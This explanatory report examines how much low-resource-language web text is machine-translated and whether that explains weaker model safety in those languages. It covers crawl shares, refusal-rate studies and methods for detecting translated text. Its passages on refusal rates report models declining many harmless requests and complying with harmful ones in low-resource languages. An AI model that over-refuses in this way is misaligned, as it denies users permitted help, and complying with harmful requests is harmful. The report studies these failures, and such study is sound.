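# Machine-translated web text and the uneven safety of language models across languages

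## Where does translation enter the making and testing of a language model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn languages from text, most of it from the web. English has plenty of web text, but many other languages have little, and much of that is machine-translated. Chatbots also tend to be less safe in those languages, complying more often with harmful requests that they would decline in English. Translated text could be the reason, if it harms a model's grasp of the language and its safety as a result. But languages with little text have several disadvantages at once, and the translated text may have nothing to do with the weaker safety.

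### From web pages to a chatbot

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts text. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, gives the example of a sentence that begins "I was a bad student, I used to skip". The model should give "class" a high probability as the next word, "rope" a low one and "clamoring" almost none.

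A model needs an enormous amount of text to get such predictions right for any sentence. Much of it comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they reach. Some developers run their own crawlers, but most open training collections start from Common Crawl, a free and regularly updated archive whose October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers then clean the text, for instance by removing duplicates, and train the model to predict it piece by piece. Nearly everything a model learns about a language comes from this stage, called pretraining.

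A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The later stages of training are easiest to see in Apertus, a Swiss public project that publishes its data and methods. Its first models learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the further training behind the next version, in order: more pretraining, finetuning on sample conversations, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and finally preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

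Safety training applies similar methods to different material. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, or trains it to recognize which of two replies is preferable. Safety training uses far less text than pretraining does, and most of its text is in English.

The arrangement is workable because of cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies something it learned in one language to another. In Nicholas and Bhatia's example, a model may never have seen the Hindi words for "cold" and "shawl" together, but it can still connect them if it has seen each near its English equivalent and the two English words near each other. Similarly, a model that learned in English to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions may also refuse it in Hindi. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag,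 2026), this benefit shrinks in languages with extremely little text, and shrinks further for harms specific to one culture.

### How unevenly text is spread

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a test of how well models command 30 languages, list each language's share of the pages in a Common Crawl archive from March 2026. Five of them show the range:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Resource tier |
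| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | high |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | high |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% | medium |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | low |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | low |

At these shares, a crawl the size of October's would contain close to 890 million pages in English and about 65,000 in Kinyarwanda. The number of speakers explains little of this gap. Tamil has more speakers than Thai but less than a seventh as many pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Arabic has 4.1% of the world's speakers but 0.7% of pages, while German has 1.6% of speakers and 5.7% of pages. Common Crawl acknowledges a lasting bias towards English.

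The tiers in the last column follow the cut-offs in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026). A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a medium-resource language between 0.1% and 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. The low tier is very wide. It includes both Tamil and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, which has roughly a five-hundredth of Tamil's share.

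Burkert and colleagues sort languages differently. They also count institutional support and the attention that leading AI companies give a language, so their top tier includes Arabic, with 0.65% of pages, and their middle tier includes Khmer, with 0.009%. Two studies of "low-resource languages" can therefore cover different languages.

Crawl share is only a proxy for how much text in a language a given model learned from. Aziz and colleagues use it because developers seldom publish their training mixtures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is typical in mentioning a "proprietary mix" of web text, other datasets and text generated by models, with no breakdown by language. It adds that output quality varies by language.

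Where a training mixture is public, it differs from the crawl. *Apertus* (2025) describes a mixture that includes only the best 10% or 33% of documents in 20 high-resource languages from a large web collection, and a random sample of documents in the remaining languages. This narrows the gap in quantity between the two groups, but the languages with the least text did not get the quality filtering that might have caught some bad translations.

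The page counts rely on software that guesses each page's language, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. The counts also don't distinguish pages written by speakers from pages translated by programs, so a language's crawl share does not indicate its translation share, the fraction of its text that was machine-translated.

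Crawl share does still track translation quality. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of crawl share. That makes the tiers useful, but it also complicates the study of safety, because language models translate worst in the languages where researchers most need translation to fill gaps.

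### What is wrong with translated text?

Machine translations can contain mistakes, but even correct ones can read oddly. "Translationese" is the name for all the traits, including errors, that set translated text apart from text first written in the language. For example, a word-for-word Spanish translation of "She put her hand in her pocket" is *Ella puso su mano en su bolsillo*. This is grammatical, and any Spanish speaker will understand it, but a Spanish writer would more naturally put *Se metió la mano en el bolsillo*, which leaves out the pronoun "she" and says "the hand" and "the pocket" where English has "her".

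One such sentence does no harm, but a model trained on thousands of them and few natural ones could learn the English habits as if they were Spanish ones. Kinyarwanda may not have enough native text to outweigh translated sentences like these, though Spanish does. Nicholas and Bhatia raise a related worry that machine-translated text can contain terms native speakers do not use.

Neuwinger and colleagues point out that translating a request usually keeps the people, groups and places of the English original. Even a flawless Khmer translation of an American text will therefore usually refer to American people and places.

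### Two ways to fail at refusing

The simplest measure of safety is the harmful refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Higher is better, but a model that declines every request would score 100% and be useless. Evaluators therefore also need the harmless refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines, where lower is better.

Aziz and colleagues measured both in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each. A judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers, sorted the replies into refusals and non-refusals. Some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese open model, show what the harmful refusal rate hides:

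| | Harmful refusal | Harmless refusal | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 89.1 points |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 7.0% | 24.1 points |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 3.7 points |
| A model that declines everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Among the six low-resource languages in the study, this model is safest in Yoruba if judged only by how often it refuses harmful requests. But it refuses about two in five requests in Yoruba whether they are harmful or harmless, so it barely distinguishes between them. It refuses fewer harmful requests in Khmer but is better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

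A strong model can also refuse too many harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on two sets of prompts. It complied with no more than about 0.5% of the translated harmful requests, but it also declined 32% of the harmless requests in one set and 45% in the other. These refusal rates are probably too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Even after a generous correction, many of the refusals were needless.

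Neither rate measures harm directly. A model that is poor at Amharic may give a muddled or irrelevant answer to a dangerous question, which is not a refusal but is not dangerous either. Some studies therefore report an attack success rate instead, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. This does not necessarily equal 100% minus the harmful refusal rate.

### Three places where translation comes in

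Pretraining text is the least controlled point at which translation enters. Website owners publish machine-translated pages, crawlers collect them, and the model learns from them. Nicholas and Bhatia noted in 2023 that web text in other languages is more often machine translated than English text. They also described developers who add translated text on purpose because they have too little other text.

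In safety training, by contrast, developers choose to translate the examples. Neuwinger and colleagues explain that native speakers who can write harmful requests and suitable replies are expensive and slow to recruit, and that human testers rarely cover small languages at scale. Translating the English examples is also difficult, because a well-trained language model is likely to refuse to translate a harmful request. They therefore replace the dangerous words in an English prompt with a placeholder such as "illicit substance", have a model translate the harmless version, and then fill in the placeholder in the target language. They produced training and test material in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts.

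Finally, translation enters through the prompts that researchers use to test safety. Aziz and colleagues used English requests that Google Translate had translated into the 22 other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes a test of 313 English requests that a model from the Chinese company Tencent translated into seven languages, including Thai and Bengali. If the translation garbles a request, the result depends as much on the translator as on the model under test. A harmful request may even become harmless in translation, and the model would then be right to answer it.

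The same translations are sometimes used for both training and testing. The XSafety collection began as a safety test of 2,800 requests. Its makers translated them by machine from the original language, for a total of ten languages, and had professionals proofread the translations twice. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports using those requests as its only multilingual queries for training. Such proofreading removes most of the errors, but it is rare in languages with few professional translators. Without it, a model could learn to refuse requests worded like machine translations, do well on a test worded the same way, and still fail to refuse when a native speaker asks in ordinary words.

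### The chain from translated text to weaker safety

The suspicion that translated web text makes models less safe depends on three claims: that much of the text in low-resource languages is translated, that training on this text makes a model worse in the language, and that a model that is worse in a language is less safe in it. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

Even if much of the text on the web is translated, a model may not have learned from it, because its developer may filter the translations out before training. This may be difficult, but if it succeeds, those translations cannot affect the model through its training data.

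Translated text does not necessarily harm a model. In a small language, the alternative is often no additional text, and a model may learn more from clumsy sentences than from none. A model can also be worse at some skills in a language than at others. Burkert and colleagues found models that translate competently but score near chance at spotting grammatical errors that linguists designed to trick them. Translated text might weaken a model's grasp of grammar without affecting its understanding of requests, which matters most for refusing harmful ones.

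It is equally unclear whether skill in a language makes a model safer in it. A model can write poor Khmer and still recognise a request for a weapon. Fluent models can also be unsafe. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied with 13.0% of harmful requests in English and an average of 5.3% across translated versions. An average over dozens of languages can obscure bad results in some of them, but this finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety simply follows command of the language.

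Even good evidence for all three claims would not isolate the effect of translated text. Low-resource languages have less text of every kind, fewer safety examples and less reliable translations of the tests, so almost anything more common in those languages will correlate with weaker safety. Researchers would have to vary the translated text while holding the other factors constant. The cleanest way would be to pretrain two models on the same amount of text in the same language, one model on native writing and the other on translations, give both the same safety training, and test them with requests that native speakers wrote.

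## How much web text in low-resource languages is machine translated?

Nobody has measured how much web text in low-resource languages is machine translated overall, but there is good evidence that the share is high in some of them. In the most direct count, at least 30% of the Yiddish pages in one widely used collection were machine translated. The share is probably low in many of the smallest languages, because popular translation programs did not cover them until recently, if at all. Most of the online text in these languages comes from the Bible.

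### Finding the same sentence in many languages

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine translation by counting the languages in which each sentence appears, which they call its multi-way parallelism, rather than by examining the wording. Publishers who use human translators usually pay for only one or two languages, whereas a program can produce thirty versions of a page for almost nothing. A sentence that exists in a dozen languages is therefore more likely to be machine-translated.

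They started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that other researchers had extracted from Common Crawl. Those researchers used LASER, a tool that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers in any language. Two sentences count as translations of each other if their numbers are unusually close, and each pair has a score for this closeness.

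Because ccMatrix contains only pairs, a sentence that exists in twelve languages is scattered across many entries. Thompson's team merged the pairs into groups, working down from the highest score. Suppose the list contains these three pairs:

1. English "hello" and Spanish "hola"
2. English "hello" and Portuguese "olá"
3. Spanish "hola" and Portuguese "olá"

Neither "hello" nor "hola" belongs to a group yet, so the program starts one with both. It then finds "hello" paired with "olá" and adds "olá" to the group. When it reaches the pair "hola" and "olá", both are already in the group, so it moves on. The group now covers three languages, so each of its sentences has a parallelism of 3. If a later pair links "olá" to "Hello!", the program adds that near-duplicate too, and a final clean-up keeps only the best-scoring sentence in each language.

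Merging removed many repeats, since the pairs contained 21.7 billion sentences in total but only 7.9 billion distinct ones. The clean-up left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, arranged in 2.2 billion groups.

A sentence can join a group by matching a single member, so some sentences in a large group may be only loose translations of each other. The program also never joins two existing groups, even if a pair connects them, so it sometimes divides the versions of a widely translated sentence between two smaller groups.

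### What the larger groups contain

Thompson and colleagues found that sentences in larger groups differ from the rest in several ways:

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences in the collection | Average translation quality | Average length in English (characters) | English sentences on conversation and opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
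| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

Groups of three or more languages (the lower three rows) contain 57.1% of the sentences. Large groups are more common in smaller languages. The average parallelism is 4.0 in the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 in the ten with the least. So if a sentence in one of those ten small languages has any translation, it typically has versions in seven or eight other languages.

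The quality scores come from quality estimation, in which a model rates a translation by comparing it with the source sentence rather than with a human translation. The team used the CometQE model to score a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions, such as English to German. Scores fell in all eight as the groups got larger. They also fell among sentences of similar length, so the shortness of widely translated sentences does not explain the drop.

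Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences into 20 topics. The share classed as conversation and opinion nearly doubled from the smallest groups to the largest. The researchers then searched the web for 100 widely translated sentences on this topic. The vast majority came from articles that needed little expertise or effort to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The English in these articles showed no signs of having been translated.

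Thompson and colleagues infer that publishers produce cheap English articles to earn advertising money, then machine-translate them to earn more in other languages. They call this part of their investigation limited. If they are right, web text in low-resource languages suffers in content as well as wording, because this filler would make up a large share of the text in a language with few pages of its own.

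### What the 57% is a percentage of

The 57.1% is a share of the sentences in the study's collection, which included only sentences that had a match in another language. People often cite the study as showing that 57% of the whole web is machine translated. Before the final clean-up, the collection contained just 9.4% of the distinct English sentences in the underlying crawls and 17.5% of the French ones. If English followed the overall pattern, only about 5% of the distinct English sentences in those crawls would be in groups of three or more languages.

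Even within the collection, the 57.1% figure includes original sentences as well as translations, so it doesn't measure machine translation. If a publisher translates an English article into eleven languages, each sentence forms a group of twelve that includes the English original. The collection has about 820 million groups of three or more languages. If each contains one original, the translations in these groups make up about 44% of all the sentences in the collection, and people wrote some of those translations. On the other hand, programs will have produced some of the translations in two-language groups, which the 44% excludes.

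Thompson and colleagues write that machine translation makes up "a large fraction" of all web content in low-resource languages, but they don't give a percentage.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Their conclusion depends on three findings: that sentences translated into many languages are mostly machine-translated, that such sentences make up most of the translated text in smaller languages, and that a large fraction of all sentences in those languages have a translation somewhere on the web.

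The evidence that widely translated sentences are machine output comes entirely from large languages. The researchers measured translation quality with CometQE, which was trained on human ratings of translations in certain language pairs. They used it where they expected it to be most accurate, on pairs among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. They did not check whether quality falls in the same way for Khmer or Yoruba. It probably does, since programs translate worse into those languages, but this is an assumption.

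Careless human translation can also produce low scores, and the merging procedure may lower the scores of large groups by letting in loose translations. Some widely translated text is certainly human work. Religious sentences make up 3.4% of the English sample in two-language groups and 5.4% in groups of eight or more, and people translated scripture long before machine translation existed. Machine translation is the best explanation for most of the rest, because it includes content such as tips for boat owners, which anyone is unlikely to have paid people to translate into a dozen languages.

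The finding that such sentences dominate the translations in smaller languages depends on LASER, which is biased towards machine translation. The researchers compared LASER's similarity scores for professional human translations and the output of five online translation systems. The machine versions scored 2.8 percentage points higher on average, and 3.9 points higher from English into Japanese. LASER is therefore more likely to miss a human translation than a machine one, which makes machine output look like a larger part of translated text than it is. But every missed translation also lowers the number of sentences known to have a translation, so the bias does not push all the results in the same direction.

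LASER misses more translations in low-resource languages, and automatic matching can also pair unrelated sentences. Audits of text in Lombard, a regional language of northern Italy and Switzerland, show how bad the matches can be. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) reports that Kreutzer and colleagues, who inspected samples from 205 language collections by hand in 2022, found only 12% of the pairs usable in a set of automatically matched English and Lombard sentences. A later audit by Ramponi, which covered that set and two others, found 12.8% of the Lombard data correct. These audits did not count machine translations, but they suggest caution about any statistic that depends on matched sentences in a very small language.

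The argument is weakest for the smallest languages, because the fraction of their sentences that have a translation is missing. The ccMatrix paper reports the total number of sentences for only the 54 largest languages. For the other 36, Thompson and colleagues could count the sentences with translations but could not calculate what fraction of the total they were. Their claim about the smallest languages assumes that a pattern among the larger ones continues. Even a known fraction would include sentences that people wrote in the language and someone later translated into English, though such sentences are probably rare in a small language.

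Common Crawl may exaggerate the fraction too. Pages often link to their translations, so Common Crawl's crawler is more likely to find a page that has translations than one that doesn't. Combining 32 crawls, as ccMatrix does, should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

Other support for the conclusion doesn't depend on LASER or CometQE. The makers of ParaCrawl, another collection of sentence pairs, told the researchers that using simple rules to filter out the output of common website translation plug-ins removed most of their pairs in low-resource languages that popular translation systems cover. This report is second-hand and, again, concerns only text that exists in two languages. Together with the earlier evidence, it makes a strong case that most of the *translated* sentences in these languages came from machines, but the case that machines produced a large share of *all* text in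 them is weaker.

The study also relies on older web crawls, from December 2017 to February 2020, which predate ChatGPT and much of the recent improvement in machine translation. Thompson and colleagues knew of no newer public collection that would let them repeat the count.

### What people find when they read newer collections

A newer collection comes from HPLT, a European academic project that cleans web text for training models. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) describe version 2.0 in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. This version covers 193 languages and draws on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The researchers ran a classifier that sorts documents by genre, and it labelled 3.3% of the English documents "Machine Translated".

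The 3.3% figure can't be applied to low-resource languages. Publishers translate from English more than into it, so English should have fewer translations than most languages. The project had also already removed pages whose code contained signs of a translation tool, so the figure covers only what remained. The classifier makes many errors as well. Its average score on a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels, where 100% is perfect, was 77% in the five languages it had trained on and 66% in eleven others. Burchell and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaning removed only a limited amount of machine-generated text, because detecting it is difficult.

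The researchers also had people read samples in 22 languages, usually 200 documents in each, and mark any that looked unnatural. The readers marked about 10% of documents on average, and up to 30% in some languages. Documents from Common Crawl's 2017–2020 crawls were about half as likely to look unnatural as those from older crawls or the Internet Archive. The researchers think this is because Common Crawl changed how it selects sites in 2017. If so, the amount of unnatural text in a collection depends partly on the crawler. ccMatrix comes from some of the years in which Common Crawl's text looked unnatural less often.

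*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger version with 30 trillion tokens. Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read an average of 348 documents per language. Under their guidelines, unnatural text included word lists meant to attract search engines, pages that are mostly menus and notices, and "very obvious machine translation". Allowing for sampling error, the share of documents with unnatural text was between 0% and 5% in Yoruba, between 10% and 21% in French, and between 24% and 30% in Czech.

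Readers marked less text as unnatural in Yoruba than in French, the opposite of what we would expect if unnatural text were a good proxy for machine translation. But readers disagree too much about what is unnatural for comparisons between languages to be reliable. Of two people who read the Czech samples, one marked 34% of the documents as unnatural and the other 1%. A single strict or lenient reader can therefore move a language from one end of the range to the other.

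The low figure for Yoruba suggests that a developer who trains on this cleaned collection will not get a Yoruba portion full of blatant nonsense, whatever the raw web contains. That portion could still contain a large amount of passable machine translation, since readers were only supposed to mark the very obvious kind. Yoruba is also the only African language among the 23, most of which are European languages with plenty of text.

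### Counting translated pages in one language

A team that knows a language can get closer to the real share of its web text that is translated. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) did this for Yiddish, which has roughly a million speakers, in *MameLoshnLM*. They examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a collection of Common Crawl text in 101 languages that many developers have used for training.

Sites that translate themselves automatically tend to leave a trace in their web addresses. The same page exists under the code for Yiddish, the code for French and the codes for many other languages. The team searched for addresses of this sort, ran a second program to check each document's language, and inspected hundreds of sites and sampled pages by hand. They sorted the pages as follows:

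| Type of page | Pages | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine translated | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

Hebrew and Yiddish share a script, which may be why the original software confused them. Once the Hebrew pages are excluded, machine translations make up 38% of the rest. Katz and colleagues treat their count as a minimum, and it could easily miss a site that publishes translations under ordinary addresses.

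This is much better evidence than a quality score, and it agrees with what Thompson and colleagues suspected about small languages. But Yiddish may be an unusually bad case. Popular translation programs have long covered it, and it has little modern web text of its own, so even a modest number of machine-translated sites can make up a large share of the total. The count is also newer than the text, since mC4 dates from 2021.

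*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) audits more recent text in Slovak, which has about five million speakers and far more web text than Yiddish. An AI agent searched for systematic defects in 26.5 million Slovak documents, crawled between 2013 and 2024, from FineWeb2, a large collection that its makers had already filtered. The agent wrote a rule to select each group of suspicious pages, and a native speaker then judged samples without knowing which rule had selected them.

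One network of sites that the agent suspected of being machine translated made up 0.28% of the documents. The native speaker found only one of 14 sampled pages defective, about the same rate as in a random sample. The pages may still be translations, because the speaker counted a page as defective only if it was junk or not properly in Slovak, and a readable translation would pass. But the result shows that a page can look machine translated to an AI model and still be acceptable to a native speaker.

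The largest defect was a network of pages that Šuppa and colleagues describe as machine-generated. It accounts for 5.3% of the Slovak documents and 12.3% of the words. It barely existed before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from 2023. The researchers do not say that these pages are translations, and a language model could have written them directly in Slovak. If it did, counting how many languages a sentence appears in would not detect them. We therefore can't use crawls from before 2020 to estimate how much machine-made text of all kinds models are trained on today.

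### Languages with little besides the Bible

Thousands of languages have hardly any machine-translated text because no popular program has been able to translate into them. Thompson and colleagues studied 90 of the most common languages on the web and did not expect their findings to apply to languages without machine translation.

*FineWeb2* (2025) divides its full collection into 1,868 parts, each for one language in one script. In 1,320 of them, about 70%, more than half the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects, and the Bible sites account for most of this. The list of Bible sites includes the Jehovah's Witnesses site, which also carries other religious writing.

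HPLT covers fewer than 200 languages, so it leaves out most of the smallest. Even so, Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages, many of them African, in which biblical sites supplied more than half the documents. In the earlier version, religious sites supplied 99% of the documents in Dyula, 96% in Fon and 94% in Tumbuka. Tumbuka had only about 4,400 documents in total, so around 260 came from other sites.

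Nearly all of this religious text is translated too, but by people, who often spend years on it. A model can learn good grammar from a Bible translation, but the text covers a narrow range of topics, with very little about modern ones such as passwords. The model may also learn an old-fashioned style that nobody uses in conversation.

The label "low-resource" is therefore a poor guide to how much of a language's web text is machine-translated. Yiddish and Tumbuka are both low-resource, but the typical bad page in Yiddish is a machine-translated advertisement or article, while Tumbuka has almost nothing except scripture. Counting how many languages a sentence appears in cannot distinguish them, because a Bible verse appears in more languages than almost any advertisement and would look like an extreme case of machine translation.

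### Small Wikipedias and the Greenlandic case

Besides the Bible, Wikipedia is the main source of text for many small languages. It supplied 90% of the Santali documents in HPLT 2.0, 80% of the Ligurian and 74% of the Waray, according to Burchell and colleagues. Developers also consider Wikipedia high-quality and often show it to a model several times during training, so bad articles in a small edition can influence the model more than the same number of bad pages elsewhere.

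A Wikipedia edition can be large without being written mostly by people. The Cebuano Wikipedia, in a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles, more than any other edition except the English one, but only 245 active users. Bots created nearly all of the articles, most notably one that inserts facts from databases into ready-made sentences. These articles are not translations, but they have a similar drawback because they contain a huge amount of text with very little variety.

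Cleaning can remove much of this text. Waray, also from the Philippines, has a Wikipedia of almost 1.3 million articles, but the Waray part of HPLT 2.0 contains only about 13,900 documents from all sources. The project discards very short and near-identical documents, which probably removed most of the Wikipedia articles that the crawls had collected.

Translation programs did worse damage to the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but in two decades only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to the site. Others filled it with machine translations, first from experimental Greenlandic programs and later from tools such as Google Translate. In September 2025, the language committee of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, decided to close the edition. In its decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee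 described most of the articles as short or unintelligible and warned that the nonsense could harm the language.

Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an account of the pressures on Greenlandic, draws on a 2025 MIT report about the site. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue it, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who could not read it. They contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. The problem may have lasted so long because the people adding articles did not know the language and hardly anyone who did was there to stop them.

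Greenlandic also shows that a language spared by machine translation may not stay that way. Once a program can produce text that resembles the language, anyone can publish pages in it, and a few enthusiastic outsiders can soon outproduce the native writers. Programs tend to become available for a small language while their output is still poor, because there is so little text to train them on. Closing the site does not undo this, because the committee asked for any remaining content to move to Wikimedia's Incubator, a site for trial editions, and the archives of earlier crawls still hold whatever pages they collected.

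Larger Wikipedia editions have the same problem but more people to deal with it. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that editors restricted several contributors who were being paid by an organisation to translate articles with AI, after discovering that the AI had added errors. The Greenlandic edition had only one active administrator to find and delete such articles.

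## Can machine-translated text be detected and removed?

Developers can find and remove some machine-translated text, but every method either misses a lot of it or also removes human writing. Simple rules catch pages where translation software has left a mark. Detectors that learn from examples catch many other translations in tests, but they do worse on text from translation systems they were not trained on. General language models, when asked to judge a text, miss most machine translations in English, Swahili and Afrikaans.

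### Marks left by translation software

Websites can use plug-ins to translate their pages automatically. Some plug-ins leave a mark in a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display the page. Bitextor's *warc2text*, a program that extracts text from web crawls, can discard every page with such a mark. The user supplies a list of rules, each specifying a type of tag, an attribute of that tag and a pattern to look for. One rule discards any page with a hidden label called "translation-stats".

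Such rules are fast and work in any language. They can also remove a great deal, as ParaCrawl's developers found. But a developer has to apply them before extracting the text from web pages, because extraction discards the code that the rules search. Burchell and colleagues did this for HPLT 2.0, searching its pages for signs of translation. Developers who start from a collection of already extracted text can't use these rules.

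Many collections keep each page's web address, and Katz and colleagues used these addresses to identify translated Yiddish pages in mC4 years after the crawl. But if a publisher pastes a translation program's output into an ordinary page, the page's code and address may not show that the text was machine-translated.

Website owners could prevent some of the problem. The European Commission offers a translation plug-in for WordPress, a popular program for building websites, that has a setting for blocking crawlers. If crawlers obey the block, the translations behind it would not end up in training collections.

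### Sentences that exist in many languages

A developer could instead delete sentences that appear in many languages, since Thompson and colleagues found good evidence that most of these are machine-translated. This works even if the translation software left no mark. But it requires a huge collection of text in many languages and a program that can match sentences between them, so it can't help someone who has only Khmer documents.

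Sentence matching also covers fewer languages than crawling. HPLT 2.0 has text in 193 languages, but Burchell and colleagues matched English sentences with sentences in only 50 other languages. They found over 29 million pairs for Finnish and about 273,000 for Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. They suspect that their software favours European languages, partly because the tools that divide text into sentences work less well for some other scripts.

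Deleting every widely translated sentence would also remove good text, including the originals, although these are rarely in small languages. It would remove scripture too, which makes up nearly all the text in languages such as Tumbuka.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort texts into categories. To detect machine translation, it needs examples of both machine-translated and human text, and reliable labels are hard to get.

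One way to detect machine translation is to train a classifier on documents that people have labelled. In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) describe the classifier that HPLT uses to sort documents by genre. They assembled 72,504 documents that people had sorted into 25 categories. The documents are in 16 languages, but two thirds are in English. They trained the classifier on only five of the languages: English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. Its scores in the other eleven ranged from 51% to 82%, and some of those tests had fewer than 100 documents. The scores also combine all 25 categories, so they don't measure how well the classifier recognises machine translation.

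Text collected as human writing may include machine translation, even if it predates ChatGPT. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) collected Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT's release as examples of human writing, using Wikipedia, news sites, educational sites and other web pages. Ozaman, a native speaker, read a random sample of 52 passages that had survived cleaning and judged that five read like machine translation. A detector trained on such a collection would learn to classify some machine translations as human writing.

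Researchers can avoid this by making the machine translations themselves. They take texts that people have translated, run the originals through translation programs, and label each translation as human or machine.

### A test with known answers

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, built their test this way for English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. For English and Spanish, they collected 60,000 sentences per language by European Union translators and used four open models to produce 60,000 machine translations from the same source sentences. This kept a detector from succeeding by learning that the two groups covered different topics. For Swahili and Afrikaans, they had only 2,000 human sentences and 2,000 machine translations per language.

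The researchers then tested detectors on new sentences. The English tests covered legislation, World Health Organization medical courses and everyday conversation. The Spanish tests covered legislation and medicine. The Swahili and Afrikaans tests used conversation and FLORES+, a standard collection of high-quality human translations. In every test, the detector had to work from the translation alone, as it would on the web, where the source text is usually unknown.

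The English and Spanish tests also included translations by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, leading commercial models of 2025. None of the detectors had been trained on output from these models, so the researchers could see how detectors perform on translations from an unfamiliar system.

### Asking a language model

The simplest method is to show a text to a general language model and ask whether a person or a machine translated it. This needs no training data and works in any language the model can read. Yemanberhan and colleagues tried it with the same three commercial models. The ranges below cover all three models and all the types of text in each language:

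| Language | Human translations recognised | Machine translations caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 68–90% | 14–30% |
| Spanish | 79–88% | 56–60% |
| Afrikaans | 78–82% | 23–33% |
| Swahili | 73–83% | 14–46% |

The models recognised most human translations largely because they answered "human" most of the time. A model that always answered "human" would score 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last. On English legislation, all three models did worse than random guessing. Claude Opus 4, for example, labelled 26% of the human translations as machine-made, but only 23% of the machine translations.

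The models did much better in Spanish, but the study does not establish why. Including six labelled examples in the prompt did not consistently help. In Spanish, the examples made the models worse, reducing the share of machine translations they caught to between 25% and 41%.

Better translations were harder to detect. With the examples in the prompt, the models flagged about 45% of the machine translations in the lowest of three quality bands and about 16% in the highest. Models have improved since 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting machine translation, but their own translations are also likely to be harder to detect.

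### How well trained detectors do

Yemanberhan and colleagues also trained two much smaller models, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, on their labelled examples. They ran each one on single sentences and on passages of up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences. The accuracy in this table is the average of two figures, the share of human translations recognised and the share of machine translations caught, so guessing scores 50%:

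| Language | Accuracy on single sentences | Accuracy on passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 51–71% | 66–86% |
| Spanish | 64–67% | 69–80% |
| Afrikaans | 64–75% | 80–97% |
| Swahili | 55–66% | 62–84% |

Single sentences rarely contain enough evidence to show whether they were machine-translated. On English medical sentences, the two detectors wrongly flagged 63% and 67% of the human translations. They did better on passages in all but one case, possibly because some signs of machine translation appear only in how sentences fit together. Ozaman found that length had a similar effect on detectors of AI-written Kazakh text. One wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages, but 24.4% when it had only the first 50 words.

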